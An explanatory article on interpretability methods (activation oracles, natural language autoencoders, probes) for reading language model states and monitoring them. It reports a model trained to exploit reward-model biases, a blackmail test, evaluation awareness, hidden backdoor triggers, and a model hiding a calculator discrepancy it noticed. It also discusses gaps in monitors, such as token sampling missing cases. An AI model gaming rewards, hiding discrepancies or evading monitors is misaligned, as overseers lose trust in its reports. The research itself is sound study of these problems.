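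Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers of this second type on more varied tasks and found that they could answer questions unlike those in their training. In one example, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without writing it. The activation oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's internal states.

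A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could guess yes from the question alone. In Anthropic's tests of its own oracles, simple rewordings also shifted scores by about 10%.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalizers that don't need to be asked a question. They used two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes a state in text. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the state from that text alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must contain a lot of information about the state.

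The process has four steps:

1. The researchers take the state at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to a standard length.
2. They insert it into a fixed prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original state.
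4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original. At the same time, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to close reconstructions.

If $h$ is the original state, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average of all states, the *fraction of variance explained* is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

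Guessing the average state every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer state in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained both copies on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

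The training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

That meaning can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify a state but misdescribe what the state does. Similarly, "the woman in the navy coat" can help you find the right person at a station even if her coat is black. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system built by Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates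 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

### Useful leads and false details

The descriptions have helped researchers find problems they might not have thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model were processing the prompt as one from a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

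The descriptions also contain many false details. For one text about Korean history, the description mentioned a source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models and grew in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different training signal to curb that growth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. A short period of this training made the descriptions substantially more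 accurate, but a long one made them vague.

These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's internal reasoning need other tests.

### Changing the state or the description

If a description comes from the state, changing the state should change the description. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by adding and subtracting states to form analogies. In the classic example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one.

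Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on *evaluation awareness*, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. They pushed Claude's states towards or away from this suspicion on six sets of test problems. On all six, the descriptions mentioned it more often after a push towards it and less often after a push away. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to the state, though a verbalizer could reflect a broad change like this and still get the details of a calculation wrong.

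The researchers also tested whether editing the description would change the model's behaviour. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to Claude's state. At a suitable strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

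A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers would be penalised. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than pushing the state in a random direction. Since the edit did not tell the model to choose an odd number, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not reappear when they ran the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

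### Predicting what a model would do

A correct account of a model's reasoning should also help predict its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then read a description of the model's state and guessed whether the square had caused the error.

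The judge's guesses improved during the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training but not in the next 400. They also didn't improve when the verbalizer was given states from more layers and positions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and others tried several methods for reading states, including autoencoders. None was better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

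A description can correctly state that the model detected the square without showing whether the square affected the answer. This is a serious limitation because people often read a model's reasoning to find out what caused its answer.

### Comparison with a reader that sees only the prompt

A verbalizer can also sound informative by repeating what was obvious from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by comparing verbalizers that read a model's states with an ordinary copy of the same model that read only the prompt. They used factual questions, such as which currency a country uses.

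| Method | Reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | states | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | states | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | prompt | 64% | 68% |

Reading the states gave no overall advantage. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's states. An ordinary Llama that read only these reconstructions averaged 64% too, so a verbalizer could do just as well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

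To separate what the target model had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people. Verbalizers that had not seen the biographies got every question wrong. Once the LatentQA verbalizer had also learned about the people, it got 15% to 33% right, depending on the question. But it also got 12% to 45% right when it was given the internal states of a model that had never learned about them, so its answers did not come only from what the target had learned.

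Each question in this test had at most ten possible answers, so a verbalizer choosing among them could get some right by chance. A linear probe trained on the states scored only 18% to 38%, so the states may not have contained much for the verbalizer to read.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which descriptions did add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own states than when it read the text. The states therefore contained information that the model did not report when asked. But whether descriptions add anything depends on the reader they are compared with. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so someone who only wanted the answer could have used a stronger model.

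An auditing experiment shows why it can matter where a verbalizer's information comes from. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents using an autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so information about the study may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the state it was reading. Its output could still give an auditor a useful lead, but might not show what the model was thinking at that moment.

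### What separate reasoning parts would change

If models separate language from reasoning, researchers might get better descriptions by reading the right parts of the model. The choice of layer already affects what the descriptions include. In the auditing experiment, descriptions from an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned biases in the scoring system. Descriptions from one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, but not the idea that connected them.

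Choosing a layer would probably not isolate reasoning, though, because Han and colleagues found language neurons and reasoning neurons in the same middle-to-late layers. Most verbalizers also read the state, which sums the outputs of all earlier parts of the model. Even if reasoning has its own neurons, their contribution reaches the verbalizer mixed with those other outputs. Researchers could try giving the verbalizer only what the reasoning neurons add to the state.

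Separation by direction poses a different problem for autoencoders. Suppose topic and wording account for 95% of the variance in a model's states, and an intermediate result along a separate direction accounts for 1%. A description that omits the intermediate result can still reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.99, even though that result may determine the model's answer.

Something like this may have happened when Bazzani and Mossing made Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without writing any steps. They checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. These mentions rose early in the autoencoder's training, then declined as the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that this information may contribute too little to reconstruction. Their test was also lenient, since a verbalizer could have recognised the type of problem and named a suitable method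 whether or not Qwen used it.

Some reasoning may have no familiar wording. For example, some models add numbers by combining rotations, a method few people would describe when explaining a sum. A verbalizer that learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking could easily describe carrying the one instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

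This risk would be more plausible if language and reasoning were separate. But even if they shared parts, the description could still be wrong, because the verbalizer could recover the prompt and generate a likely description from that alone.

### Probes as monitors

A probe outputs only a score, so it avoids the problem of wording. It is also less able than a verbalizer to add information that is not in the state.

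Probes also need far less computation. At 500 tokens per description, describing every state in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum per state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use autoencoders on every token of transcripts much longer than this, and usually read only selected passages. When checking for evaluation awareness, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, this sampling missed some cases in which Claude had openly written that it suspected it was being tested.

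A probe finds only what researchers trained it to find. A probe for deception would not have revealed that Claude had classified an English-speaking user as Russian. A probe can also fail at its intended task when the wording is unfamiliar, or track a pattern that has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Verbalizers and more limited tools can therefore complement each other. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. Researchers checked this by tracing the features behind the answer, and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active while Claude was still reading the problem.
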